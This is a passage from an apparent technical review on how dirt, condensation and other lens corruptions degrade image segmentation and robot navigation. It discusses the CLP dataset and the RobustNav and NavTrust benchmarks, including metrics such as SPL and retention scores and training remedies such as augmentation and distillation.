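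A network trained on clean images scored a mean IoU of 56.6% on clean images and 34.8% on dirty versions of them. Training on images with generated dirt raised the score on dirty images to 48.2% but lowered the score on clean images to 52.1%. The same software generated the dirt for training and testing, so the network may do less well with real mud. Data augmentation similarly helped most on corruptions that resembled the training images.

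In another experiment in *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář and colleagues compared generated dirt with real dirt more directly by training networks to find dirt and testing them on 2,000 real images. Accuracy was 74.0% with 8,000 real training images, 47.4% with 8,000 generated ones, and 91.7% with both sets together. People without experience in the field could not distinguish the generated images from real ones. Dirt that looks convincing to a person can evidently still be a poor substitute for real dirt in training, though it is a useful addition. The real images came from a limited range of situations, so the gain from adding generated ones could be smaller elsewhere.

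### The CLP dataset

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) combined real contamination with matched clean images and segmentation labels in *CLP*, short for "contaminated lens protector". A lens protector is the flat window that covers the lens in many cars and robots. The researchers 3D-printed a holder that keeps a glass plate 0, 1, 3 or 5 cm in front of a smartphone camera. They splashed thick mud onto some plates, sprayed water onto others, and held others in steam to produce condensation.

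The dataset has 300 still scenes, indoors and outdoors, by day and by night. Each scene has nine pictures: one without glass, and two at each of the four distances, one through clean glass and one through contaminated glass. Each scene uses only one kind of contaminant. Annotators could not reliably label objects behind mud, so they labelled the picture without glass, and Park and colleagues reused those labels for the other eight. The labels cover 114 classes, including cups, cables and door handles.

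This only works if the pictures line up, so the team matched distinctive points between them and found that most agreed to within one pixel. Condensation gave the worst result, with about 65% of pairs below one pixel at 0 and 1 cm, which the team attributes to the difficulty of finding points in a blurred image. The glass itself had little effect, as *CLP* reports mean IoUs at most 0.6 points lower through clean glass than without it.

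The table gives the mean IoU on the 60 test scenes for the two networks with the highest averages. DINOv2 is a large vision encoder. Park and colleagues left it unchanged and added a part, trained on CLP, that turns its output into labels. SoMA adapts the same encoder but was trained only on pictures without glass.

| Network and plate | 0 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, clean glass | 53.3% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
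| DINOv2, water | 56.0% | 53.8% | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| DINOv2, condensation | 40.3% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 39.3% |
| DINOv2, mud | 40.2% | 35.9% | 31.7% | 24.2% |
| SoMA, clean glass | 57.4% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 57.5% |
| SoMA, water | 55.2% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 51.5% |
| SoMA, condensation | 32.7% | 36.9% | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| SoMA, mud | 36.1% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 22.5% |

Mud and condensation are much worse than water. Water probably doesn't help DINOv2, even though the model scores higher through water than through clean glass. Each scene has only one contaminant, so the water and clean scores come from different sets of scenes, and the water scenes may be easier. The comparison between distances is more reliable because the same plates and scenes appear at all four.

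SoMA had never trained on dirty images, but it did better than two methods that had trained on them without labels. The encoder it shares with DINOv2 may explain much of this. Size alone is not enough, since SAM, another large model, did much worse than both SoMA and DINOv2.

Averages over 114 classes hide large differences between objects. In a comparison of four networks by class, three had an IoU below 2% for pens behind mud, while SoMA reached 41.8%. Three of the four scored above 70% for keyboards behind mud. *CLP* does not give matching scores for clean glass, and pens may be hard to segment even without mud. Still, a robot has to precisely locate the thin objects that are easiest to lose behind mud.

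### Why mud was worse farther from the lens

The mud results can fit the optical model, even though the model predicts that a single fleck's shadow shrinks as the window moves away from the lens. At five times the distance, the shadow is a fifth as wide and covers a twenty-fifth of the area. But Park and colleagues splashed mud over a plate, and a camera sees more of the plate when the plate is farther away. A camera with a 70-degree view sees a strip about 1.4 cm wide at 1 cm and 7 cm wide at 5 cm. If the mud is evenly spread, 25 times as many flecks come into view, each casting a shadow with a twenty-fifth of the area, so the share of the picture in shadow stays about the same.

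The pattern does change with the distance between the glass and the lens. When the glass is close to the lens, neighbouring pixels receive light through almost the same patch of it, so the mud darkens the image gradually and the outlines of objects can remain visible. At 5 cm, the pixels receive light through different patches, and the same mud appears as many smaller spots with sharper edges. Such spots plausibly cause more errors in a segmentation network than a smooth shadow does.

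This makes the results compatible with the optical model but doesn't confirm it. Uneven mud could produce the same trend, for example if the middle of the plate, which is all the camera sees at close range, was cleaner than the rest. Park and colleagues also compared the contaminated pictures pixel by pixel and concluded that the position and extent of the dirt often matter more than the distance.

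Condensation fits the model more simply. Its drops are so small that each pixel's light passes through many of them wherever the plate is, so moving the plate should make little difference. DINOv2's scores vary by only about three points as the plate moves, with no steady trend.

### What restoring the images gained

Researchers can also use matched pairs to train networks that remove the dirt from a picture. Park and colleagues trained four such networks and measured the results by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the restored picture gets closer to the clean one. The best network, DiffUIR, reached about 31.5 decibels for water and 24 for mud, or typical errors of about 7 and 16 grey levels out of 255.

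The restored pictures hardly helped segmentation:

| Segmentation network | Restoration | Mean IoU | Correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | none | 45.4% | 78.6% |
| DINOv2 | DiffUIR | 45.4% | 74.2% |
| DINOv2 | NAFNet | 43.6% | 74.2% |
| Mask2Former | none | 33.4% | 66.8% |
| Mask2Former | DiffUIR | 33.6% | 68.3% |
| Mask2Former | NAFNet | 33.5% | 66.9% |

Restoring the images raised mean IoU by at most 0.2 points, and it made the stronger segmentation network less accurate. Hendrycks and Dietterich got a similar result when they removed noise before classification. However, the averages without restoration include pictures taken through clean glass, and those with restoration presumably do too. Damage to the clean pictures could therefore offset a real improvement on muddy ones, which would be a reason to restore an image only when the lens is dirty.

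PSNR is also a poor guide to whether a network can use the picture. For mud, DiffUIR's PSNR was almost the same at 1, 3 and 5 cm (24.0, 24.0 and 24.1 decibels), while DINOv2's mean IoU on the unrestored pictures fell from 35.9% to 24.2%.

Even training on real dirt does not transfer fully to other real dirt. *SIDL* (2025), an earlier dataset, contains pictures taken through smartphone lenses dirtied with water drops, fingerprints and dust, each with a clean reference. When Park and colleagues trained two restoration networks on *SIDL* and tested them on CLP, both did worse than when trained on CLP. The size of the gap is uncertain because their main paper gives 6.9 decibels for NAFNet on mud, while its supplement gives 2.6.

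### Why coverage is a poor measure of harm to a robot

All these results are open loop, because the networks only labelled or repaired stored images. Neither Valeo's team nor Park and colleagues tested whether a robot could finish a task with a dirty lens, so a mean IoU of 24% behind mud can't be converted into a success rate.

Coverage, the share of the image that is soiled, also can't show how much the dirt will hinder a robot's task. The black core of the 3 mm mud fleck covers only about 50 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, or 0.1% of the picture, but it can hide the handle of a mug 1 m away. A thin film of grease covers the whole picture, yet the robot may still see the handle well enough to grasp it. Measuring coverage in a 4 by 4 grid of tiles doesn't solve the problem, because the core fills only 1.6% of one tile, far less than TiledSoilingNet's typical error of ten percentage points.

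The position of dirt on the lens also matters for cars. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026) reports tests of object detectors on six simulated traffic scenes, each with a clean version and ten versions with increasing amounts of mud. Mud near the centre of the image significantly affected detection, beyond the effect of the total area covered. For a robot arm, the critical area is where the gripper meets the object, which may not be at the centre.

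Valeo's engineers introduced coverage to decide when to wash a lens, and it suits that purpose. They also wanted to keep using the clean parts of an image while trusting the dirty parts less. Software that outputs a map of labels can do this by ignoring the labels in dirty tiles. But a robot's policy combines the whole image into one action, so its output has no separate dirty part to ignore.

The harm also depends on when the spot covers something important. With a fixed camera above the table, a small opaque spot may hide nothing useful until the gripper passes behind it. If the policy replans at that moment, it has to close the gripper on a handle that the spot hides. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the fingertips stay at nearly the same place in its image, and a spot of mud over them hides them at every replan.

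## RobustNav, the same corruptions in classification and in navigation

Testing whether a classifier's scores on corrupted images predict how well a robot will do requires applying the same corruptions to both. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) did this with simulated robots that find their way through apartments. The robots' visual encoder was ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, and the team also measured how well ResNet-18 labelled corrupted ImageNet photographs.

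### Two tasks in fifteen apartments

In point navigation, the robot has to reach a coordinate, such as a spot 3 m ahead and 2 m to the left. A simulated GPS and compass always give it the distance and direction to the spot, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 m. In object navigation, it has to find an object from one of 12 categories, such as a mug or a television. It gets no position readings, and it succeeds if it stops within 1 m of the object and has it in view.

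ResNet-18 turns each 224-pixel-wide image into a set of features. A second network, which keeps a memory of earlier images, chooses one action: move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, or end the episode. For object navigation, the robot can also tilt its view up or down. It takes a new image after every action, and the simulator stops the episode after 300 actions. According to the supplement to *RobustNav*, ResNet-18 stayed frozen while the rest of the policy learned by trial and error, using a clean camera in 60 apartments. Each task had one policy that used only a colour (RGB) camera and another that also used a depth sensor, which measures the distance to whatever is in view.

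Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the policies in 15 other apartments, with 1,100 episodes of point navigation and 1,095 of object navigation. Four of their seven visual corruptions (spatter, defocus, motion blur and speckle noise) come from ImageNet-C and its extra set, although the supplement describes the defocus as a Gaussian blur rather than a disc-shaped one. The other three are dim lighting, a camera view narrowed from 79 to 39.5 degrees, and pictures of a cracked lens laid over the image. The crack stays the same within each apartment, but the team does not say whether the spatter also stays in place from frame to frame, as dirt on a real lens would.

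### Success weighted by path length

A robot with a dirty camera may reach the mug only after wandering through every room. The success rate hides this, so navigation researchers also report success weighted by path length, or SPL, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed as a common standard:

SPL = average over all episodes of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

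S is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route taken. A robot that succeeds by a 5 m route when the shortest is 4 m scores 0.8. If it fails the next episode, its SPL over the two is 0.4.

Anderson and colleagues also recommended requiring the robot to signal that it has arrived. Otherwise, a robot that rolled past the mug without recognising it would count as successful.

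SPL is still widely used, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric. But it measures only distance. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that it doesn't penalize turning on the spot, so a robot with a smudged lens could spend fifty actions turning and still get a perfect score.

Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful routes. For point navigation with an RGB camera, this is 84% (83.1/98.8) with a clean image and 71% (53.6/75.9) with defocus blur. The blur made the robot fail more often and take longer detours when it succeeded.

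### The classifier's ranking and the robots' rankings

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet and the robots' success rates. The robots faced severity 5 for every corruption that has severity levels. The paper gives no severity for the classifier, but the classifier's scores are low enough to suggest severity 5 there too.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 accuracy | Point, RGB | Point, RGB and depth | Object, RGB | Object, RGB and depth |
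|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Camera crack | 57.7% | 82.1% | 95.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |
| Narrower view | 45.4% | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Low lighting | 35.8% | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Spatter | 19.7% | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |
| Motion blur | 10.1% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Defocus | 9.4% | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
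| Speckle noise | 7.8% | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

If classification predicted navigation, the corruptions would rank in about the same order in each column. Spearman's rank correlation measures this, with 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For n corruptions without ties, where d is the difference between a corruption's two ranks, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

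For point navigation with RGB, the sum of d² is 54, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 54/(7 × 48) = 0.04, or practically none. Motion blur moves from fifth place for the classifier to first for the robot, which it barely affects. The narrower view drops from second to sixth, and spatter from fourth to last. Spatter is almost as harmful as a broken motor, since success fell to 20.6% when Chattopadhyay and colleagues disabled turning in one direction.

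Random variation between test runs doesn't explain the disagreement. The supplement reports averages over three runs, with standard errors below one percentage point for this robot, and the corruptions rank in the same order. But the correlation is computed from only seven corruptions, so one or two of them can change it a lot. It rises to 0.31 without the narrower view, and to 0.6 without spatter as well.

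It makes sense to leave out the narrower view because it affects the information needed for classification and for navigation rather differently. The team could not change the camera that took the ImageNet photographs, so they imitated a narrower view by cropping each photograph to its centre. The crop usually keeps the subject, because photographers usually put it in the centre. But a robot with half its field of view no longer sees the table leg beside it.

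### Finding a route and recognising a mug

Blur makes classification harder because many ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds, differ only in fine detail. A robot navigating to a coordinate mainly has to find gaps between large objects, and a doorway remains visible in a blurred image. Spatter may leave enough of the image to label a dog, but a dark spot over the floor could look like an obstacle. This would explain why motion blur is more harmful than spatter in classification but less harmful in navigation, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test this explanation.

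Point navigation doesn't require a camera. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) reports that agents trained without vision, which sensed only their own movement, reached 95.1% of their goals in new environments. In RobustNav, a robot with a spattered camera reached only 33.6%. The environments and training differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the missing parts of the image alone can hardly account for such a low score. More likely, the robot had learned to rely on its camera and kept relying on it when the image was misleading.

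Object navigation resembles classification more closely because the robot has to recognise its target. With RGB alone, the rank correlation with the classifier is 0.21, but the success rates with corruption all lie between 5.0% and 10.8%, which makes their order hard to establish. With depth added, the correlation is 0.46, and if the narrower view is left out, the other six corruptions rank in exactly the same order as for the classifier. In the averages over three runs, only defocus and speckle noise swap places, and their success rates are 0.03 points apart.

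This is consistent with the robot using its depth sensor to avoid the walls and its colour camera mostly to recognise the mug. The agreement is only suggestive, because it appears in one of four comparisons, after one corruption is removed, and the six success rates span less than six points.

The team's test of an object detector suggests the same. They trained Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, on images from the AI2-THOR simulator and scored it on the 12 target categories. Its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and correctly locating objects, fell from 62.9 on clean images to 8.0 with spatter and 6.6 with low lighting. Chattopadhyay and colleagues contrast these similar drops with the robots' results, in which spatter seemed much worse than low lighting. That is true of point navigation with RGB, where success was 33.6% with spatter and 94.4% with low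 lighting. But in object navigation with depth, success was 21.1% with spatter and 21.6% with low lighting, about as close as the detector's two scores.

### How the robots fail

Chattopadhyay and colleagues recorded how the RGB robots behaved with a clean camera, with defocus and with speckle noise, but did not publish the same measurements for spatter.

| Measurement | Point, clean | Point, defocus | Point, speckle | Object, clean | Object, defocus | Object, speckle |
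|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per episode | 2.6 | 14.6 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Closest approach to goal | 0.11 m | 0.97 m | 1.15 m | 0.79 m | 2.00 m | 1.61 m |
| "End" actions out of range | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% | 73.5% |
| Steps in range without ending | 54.0% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 79.0% | 95.8% | 91.6% |

With defocus, the point-navigation robot collided more than five times as often as with a clean camera, but it hardly ever ended an episode in the wrong place. This isn't surprising, since its GPS gives the remaining distance whatever the camera shows. About 24% of the episodes failed, and nearly all of these must have run to the limit of 300 actions. The closest approach to the goal averaged 0.97 m over all episodes. If the successful episodes came as close as they did with a clean camera, the closest approach in the failed ones averaged about 3.7 m, so the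 robot was evidently getting stuck or lost well before the goal.

The object-navigation robot also often stopped at the wrong time. Even with a clean camera, it was out of range for 62% of its "end" actions, and defocus raised this to 79%. It also failed to stop in most of the steps in which the mug was close enough and in view. A high value on this last measure does not necessarily mean that the robot failed the task. A robot that comes into range and stops one step later already scores 50%, so the point-navigation robot could score 54% and still succeed in almost every episode.

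To measure how much the stopping errors mattered, RobustNav had the simulator end each episode as soon as the object was in range. This raised success in object navigation by 7.1 points, to about 38%, with a clean camera and by 14.0 points, to about 19%, with a defocused one. Perfect stopping reduced the gap between the two from 26 points to 19. The remaining 19 points come from episodes in which the robot with the defocused camera never got close enough to the object while it was in view.

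A classifier has no equivalent of these failures. It can mislabel a blurred mug, but it can't spend 300 actions bumping into a sofa.

### Longer routes, depth sensors and double faults

The loss was also much larger on longer routes. With spatter, the point-navigation robot with RGB succeeded in 74.9% of the episodes with a shortest route of up to 2.28 m, in 18.7% of those between 2.28 and 4.39 m, and in 10.2% of the longer ones. With a clean camera, it succeeded in at least 97.9% of each group. Longer routes give the robot more chances to go wrong, but they also pass more furniture and doorways, so these results don't isolate the effect of distance. How harmful spatter appears in a benchmark therefore depends partly on its mix of short and long routes.

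The depth sensor almost eliminated the problem in point navigation, where success with spatter was 98.9%. However, the depth sensor was always clean in the main experiment. On a real robot it may sit beside the colour camera, where the same splash of mud could cover both. RobustNav did not simulate dirt on the depth sensor, but its supplement includes a test with noisy depth readings. With clean colour images, this noise lowered success from 98.5% to 85.3%. Adding speckle noise to the colour images lowered it further, to 75.1%, although the same speckle noise had done no harm when the depth readings were clean.

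Two mild corruptions could also greatly reduce success when combined. For point navigation with RGB, success was 82.1% with the cracked lens and 95.7% with motion blur. If each had reduced success by the same proportion as it did alone, about 80% of episodes with both would have succeeded, but only 26.0% did. A moving robot with a cracked or dirty lens will often have some motion blur too, so testing one corruption at a time can make a robot look much safer than it is.

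The ranking of the corruptions also depends on the robot's design. The supplement reports tests of Occupancy Anticipation, a program that builds a map as the robot moves and won the 2020 Habitat Challenge, a navigation competition. Using RGB in a different set of buildings, it succeeded in 88.9% of episodes with clean images, 63.3% with low lighting and 47.5% with spatter. Low lighting lowered its success rate by 25.6 points, compared with 4.5 for the robot without a map. With spatter, its average episode grew from 241 steps to 728, and in successful episodes the shortest route was on average 39% as long as the route taken.

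In *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents*, Rajič (2022) tested two entries from the following year's challenge. Both did worse overall under corruption, but one handled several corruptions easily. Rajič attributes this to its visual odometry, which estimates the robot's movement from its images and which the developers designed to be robust.

### What augmentation and adaptation recovered

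Chattopadhyay and colleagues then tried two ways to make the point-navigation robot with RGB more robust. The first was data augmentation, in which they randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured the training images. The second was self-supervised adaptation, in which the robot continues to learn in the corrupted apartments by practising a task for which it can generate the answers itself, without any reward for reaching the goal. In action prediction, it has to identify the action it took between two images. In rotation prediction, the software turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify the angle.

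The robot had about 166,000 steps to adapt, which would take the small robot that the simulator imitates at most 2.4 days of driving. The table gives the success rates.

| Training | Clean | Narrower view | Defocus | Crack | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 42.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33.6% |
| Data augmentation | 98.5% | 71.7% | 81.3% | 88.4% | 23.9% |
| Action prediction, before adapting | 98.5% | 45.7% | 83.4% | 72.7% | 20.4% |
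| Action prediction, after adapting | 37.3% | 32.9% | 41.0% | 57.9% | 14.2% |
| Rotation prediction, before adapting | 98.7% | 45.0% | 32.2% | 67.1% | 23.5% |
| Rotation prediction, after adapting | 94.6% | 50.6% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| Further training with rewards | – | 72.9% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 91.8% |

As Mintun and colleagues' results would suggest, augmentation helped most with the narrower view, which random crops resemble. It made spatter worse.

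Adaptation by action prediction made results worse in every column, including the one for a clean camera. Among the methods that don't use rewards, rotation prediction gave by far the best result for spatter, 27.5 points above ordinary training, but it lowered the result for a cracked lens by 21.7 points. A robot would therefore need to distinguish a crack from a splash of mud before adapting this way. For most dirt on a real lens, wiping would also be quicker than adapting over 2.4 days of driving.

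Further training with rewards recovered nearly all the lost performance, except with the narrower view. The team calls this an informal upper limit because the rewards depend on the true length of the remaining route, which a robot in an unfamiliar home would not know. They also chose 166,000 steps because this training needed about that many, and the robot practised in the apartments used for the test, so it may have learned their layout. Even so, the 91.8% result with spatter suggests that the spattered images still contained most of the information the robot needed.

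### Predicting navigation from classification

For point navigation, ResNet-18's accuracy was almost useless for predicting which corruption would harm the robot most. Someone relying on it would have given protection against motion blur priority over protection against mud. For object navigation with a clean depth sensor, ranking the corruptions by ResNet-18's accuracy gave a fairly good order, but the accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the loss. For example, defocus removed 87% of the classifier's accuracy and 46% of the robot's success.

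The training experiments also show how much navigation success depends on the rest of the policy. All the robots started from the same ResNet-18, so its classification score was the same for all of them. But with defocus, before adapting, the robot trained with action prediction succeeded in 83.4% of episodes and the one trained with rotation prediction succeeded in 32.2%.

RobustNav can't show whether an encoder with a better ImageNet-C score would make a better robot, because that would require testing several encoders in the same robot. Its policies are also small by current standards, and *NavTrust* (2026) describes newer navigation systems built on large pretrained models.

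## NavTrust, seven navigation agents with spattered and smudged cameras

*NavTrust*, by Yash Chaudhary, Huaide Jiang and seven colleagues, tests seven recent navigation agents in simulated buildings, giving them corrupted colour images, depth readings and instructions. An agent here is the policy plus any map or other software it uses.

### Seven agents and two tasks

Three of the agents follow written directions, such as "walk past the sofa and stop at the second door", along routes from two collections, R2R and RxR. The other four search for an object, such as a bed or a television, in HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings.

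| Agent | Task | Camera input | How it chooses where to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | directions | RGB video | one network outputs the next movement |
| Uni-NaVid | directions | RGB video | one network outputs the next movement |
| ETPNav | directions | RGB and depth, all round | a planner picks a place from a graph |
| PSL | object search | RGB | a trained policy compares the view with the goal |
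| L3MVN | object search | RGB and depth | a language model ranks the unexplored edges of a map |
| VLFM | object search | RGB and depth | a vision-language model ranks the unexplored edges of a map |
| WMNav | object search | RGB and depth, all round | a vision-language model scores directions, and a map stores the scores |

*NaVid* (2024) describes an agent that works without depth data or odometry (a running estimate of the robot's own movement). *Uni-NaVid* (2024) extends the approach to four kinds of navigation and trains on 3.6 million examples. Both agents are end-to-end, meaning a single network turns the images and the instruction into a movement, with no separate component to track the walls. PSL, from *Prioritized Semantic Learning for Zero-shot Instance Navigation* (2024), adds to CLIP a trained module that works out how the view differs from the goal.

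*VLFM* (Yokoyama, Ha and colleagues, 2023) uses separate components to navigate and to detect the target object. The agent builds a floor map from depth and odometry and marks its frontiers, the boundaries between explored and unexplored areas. The vision-language model BLIP-2 scores how well the current RGB image matches a sentence saying that the target seems to be ahead, and the agent drives to the frontier with the best score. The network that steers it there uses depth but not RGB. An object detector decides whether the target is in view.

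L3MVN (Yu, Kasaei and Cao, 2023) uses a similar map, but a segmentation network names the objects near each frontier and a text-only language model estimates which of them usually occur near the target. WMNav (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turns on the spot and takes six images. A vision-language model then rates each direction from 0 to 10 for the chance of finding the target there, and WMNav uses depth readings to project the ratings onto a map. ETPNav predicts possible stopping points from depth alone and links them into a graph.

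### Five ways to spoil the colour image

*NavTrust* applies eight corruptions to the RGB images, on a severity scale from 0 to 1. The default is 0.5 for RxR and HM3D and 0.6 for R2R. Three of the eight are motion blur and low light with and without noise. The other five are closer to a dirty or faulty camera. They include spatter and defocus, which RobustNav also used, and three others:

- Flare adds the stray light of a bright lamp or the sun.
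- "Foreign object" puts a black disc at the centre of the image, standing for a smudge on the lens.
- "Black-out" makes whole frames go black, as a failing camera or cable might.

The disc represents something on the lens with a transmission of 0, meaning it lets no light through, so it resembles a fleck of mud more than a fingerprint. It also covers the doorway straight ahead, which is a problem for a robot whose camera faces the way it is moving.

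### The performance retention score

To compare agents with different clean success rates, the benchmark divides each agent's corrupted performance by its clean performance and averages the result over the corruptions:

retention score = average over corruptions of (performance with the corruption / clean performance)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of clean episodes, 54% with spatter, 48% with defocus and 36% with the disc. The three ratios are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and their average, 0.77, is its score. A poor agent that succeeds in 10% of clean episodes and 9% with each corruption scores 0.9, although the better agent succeeds four times as often even with the disc. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the score becomes uninformative for agents with very low success, and they also report the plain success rates.

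An agent that ignored its RGB images entirely would score 1.

### What the corruptions cost

Spatter, defocus and flare lowered success by about 6 to 7 percentage points on average, with larger losses for the RGB-only agents. *FlowDec* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) separately tested NaVid with defocus and found similar losses. Success fell from 41.4% to 33.1% on 1,839 R2R episodes and from 45.7% to 40.6% on 3,669 RxR episodes. These losses are much smaller than the 65-point drop that spatter caused for one of the 2021 robots, but that robot faced the highest severity, so the comparison doesn't show that newer agents are more robust.

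The black disc was more harmful. With it, NaVid and Uni-NaVid each lost about 13 points on RxR, and PSL lost 28 points on HM3D. Whole-frame dropout lowered the same three agents' scores by 22, 25 and 27 points, so for PSL, blocking the middle of the picture was about as bad as losing whole frames. Among the agents with depth, ETPNav lost 15 points to dropout on RxR and L3MVN lost none.

Over all eight RGB corruptions, VLFM had the best retention score, 0.94. Uni-NaVid scored 0.64 and NaVid 0.62 on RxR. VLFM succeeded in 50% of clean episodes and therefore in about 47% of corrupted ones, so its high score isn't the result of a low clean success rate. Uni-NaVid succeeded in 59% of clean episodes with American English instructions and 55% with Indian English ones, so its score of 0.64 implies a success rate of about 36% with corruption.

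For a smudge, 0.64 is probably too low. Uni-NaVid lost 13 points from about 57% with the disc in view, so it kept 77% of its performance. Harsher corruptions such as dropout pulled its average down.

The score also depends on the routes. NaVid's average retention over the twelve corruptions that Zhang and Chen tested is 0.62 on R2R and 0.77 on RxR, a difference of 0.15. That is half the gap between VLFM and Uni-NaVid, which performed different tasks. The two route collections gave similar scores in *NavTrust*, so the effect isn't universal, but I would not read much into small differences between agents on different tasks.

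### Why VLFM kept working

Chaudhary and colleagues give two reasons for VLFM's result. Its map comes from depth, so bad colour images don't distort it, and BLIP-2 learned from such varied pictures that it relies less on fine detail.

The evidence for the first reason is fairly good. VLFM doesn't use the colour camera to steer, so a smudge on that camera can't steer it into a wall. L3MVN also maps with depth, and dropout didn't lower its performance even though it has no vision-language model. When the benchmark added Gaussian noise to the depth readings instead, VLFM's success fell from 50% to 0%. The score of 0.94 is therefore for an agent whose most important sensor was still clean.

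The second reason is harder to support. PSL builds on CLIP, which was also trained on a huge and varied collection of pictures, yet PSL had some of the largest losses. NaVid and Uni-NaVid also contain large pretrained vision-language models. In VLFM, BLIP-2 only ranks the frontiers, while the detector has to recognise the bed. If spatter had prevented that, VLFM would have failed however well BLIP-2 ranked the frontiers. Perhaps the detector still worked because the robot passes many viewpoints, and one good view of the bed can be enough.

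BLIP-2's ranking must still have been useful. In Yu and colleagues' tests on HM3D, a robot that explored frontiers without a language model found its target in 23.7% of episodes, compared with 50.4% when a language model ranked the frontiers. That was a different system with clean images, but it suggests VLFM would have lost far more than 6% of its success if the corruptions had scrambled BLIP-2's scores.

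Part of the protection may come from how VLFM combines those scores, taking a weighted average where a new view overlaps an old one. With clean images on HM3D, Yokoyama and colleagues measured 52.5% success with averaging and 44.5% when each new score replaced the old one. Averaging should help most against noise that changes from frame to frame, and less against a smudge that biases every score in the same direction.

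WMNav keeps the lowest rating each place has received instead of averaging, so one bad view can lower the right room's rating for the rest of the episode. It still retained most of its success, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute partly to its panoramic view. That is plausible for the disc, because if neighbouring images overlap, whatever the disc hides in one appears nearer the edge of the next.

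The end-to-end agents differ from VLFM in at least two other ways that could explain the gap:

- **Stopping.** VLFM stops when its depth readings put the detected object within range, whereas NaVid has to judge from its images that it has reached the end of the route. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) reports that a faster version of HAMT, an older agent that follows directions, could still get to its target with a spattered camera but struggled to stop there.
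- **Memory.** NaVid bases each decision on earlier images as well as the current one, so a smudge spoils its record of the route too. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) measured this effect in three other agents by blurring the older part of their stored images. With half the images blurred, success fell from 56.0% to 50.0%, from 48.5% to 44.0% and from 58.2% to 49.3%. With 90% blurred, it fell to 35.8%, 21.6% and 15.7%.

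NavTrust compares seven complete agents, so it can't separate these causes. That would require changing one part at a time, for example replacing BLIP-2 in VLFM. I think the depth map is the best-supported explanation, but it may protect a real robot less than a simulated one. When Yokoyama and colleagues put VLFM on a Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, the depth sensor in its gripper had too short a range. They used software to estimate the target's distance from the gripper's colour image, so a smudge on that lens could have spoiled both the recognition of the target and the estimate of its position. The robot's body had separate depth cameras for detecting obstacles.

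### Training with corrupted images

Chaudhary and colleagues tried several remedies on ETPNav, using a subset of R2R. The simplest was data augmentation with the benchmark's own corruptions. One version picked a new corruption for every frame, while the other kept one corruption for the whole episode, as a smudge would stay on a lens.

NavTrust also tests distillation, in which a teacher network trained on corrupted images guides a student that is learning in corrupted surroundings. The student learns to match the teacher's internal representations as well as its choices. The last remedy, adapters, adds small trainable layers to the image encoders and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged, so only 4% of the parameters change.

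The table gives ETPNav's success rates after training. Its clean success rate before any of this was 65%.

| Corruption | New corruption per frame | One corruption per episode | Distillation | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatter | 59% | 62% | 66% | 16% |
| Defocus | 51% | 60% | 59% | 14% |
| Flare | 62% | 60% | 56% | 24% |
| Central disc | 59% | 60% | 61% | 21% |
| Whole-frame dropout | 58% | 52% | 61% | 26% |
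| Motion blur | 52% | 66% | 62% | 16% |
| Low light | 62% | 62% | 61% | 22% |
| Low light with noise | 58% | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| Retention score | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

Training with one corruption per episode gave a better average than changing the corruption every frame, 0.92 against 0.89. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that ETPNav can update its graph consistently when the corruption stays the same, while corruption that changes every frame disrupts its predictions. But the whole advantage comes from the two kinds of blur, and on the other six corruptions per-frame training was ahead by about one point on average. In the cases most like dirt, per-episode training led by three points on spatter and one point on the disc. If the subset had 100 episodes, a success rate near 60% would have a standard error of about five points, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

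It still seems sensible to train for a dirty lens with dirt that stays in place from frame to frame, but the table isn't much evidence for it. Per-frame training did better on dropout by six points, perhaps because a camera that loses only some frames is closer to what that training simulates.

Two refinements of per-episode training made little difference. Showing the agent more of the corruptions on which it did badly raised the retention score to 0.93, and increasing the severity of the RGB corruptions in training to 0.9 raised it to 0.94. Distillation did about as well with corrupted RGB, and its benefit was clearer with corrupted depth, where it scored 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best augmentation. All these tests used the same types of corruption as the training, and Mintun and colleagues' results for classifiers suggest that the gains would shrink with types of dirt that were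 not in the training.

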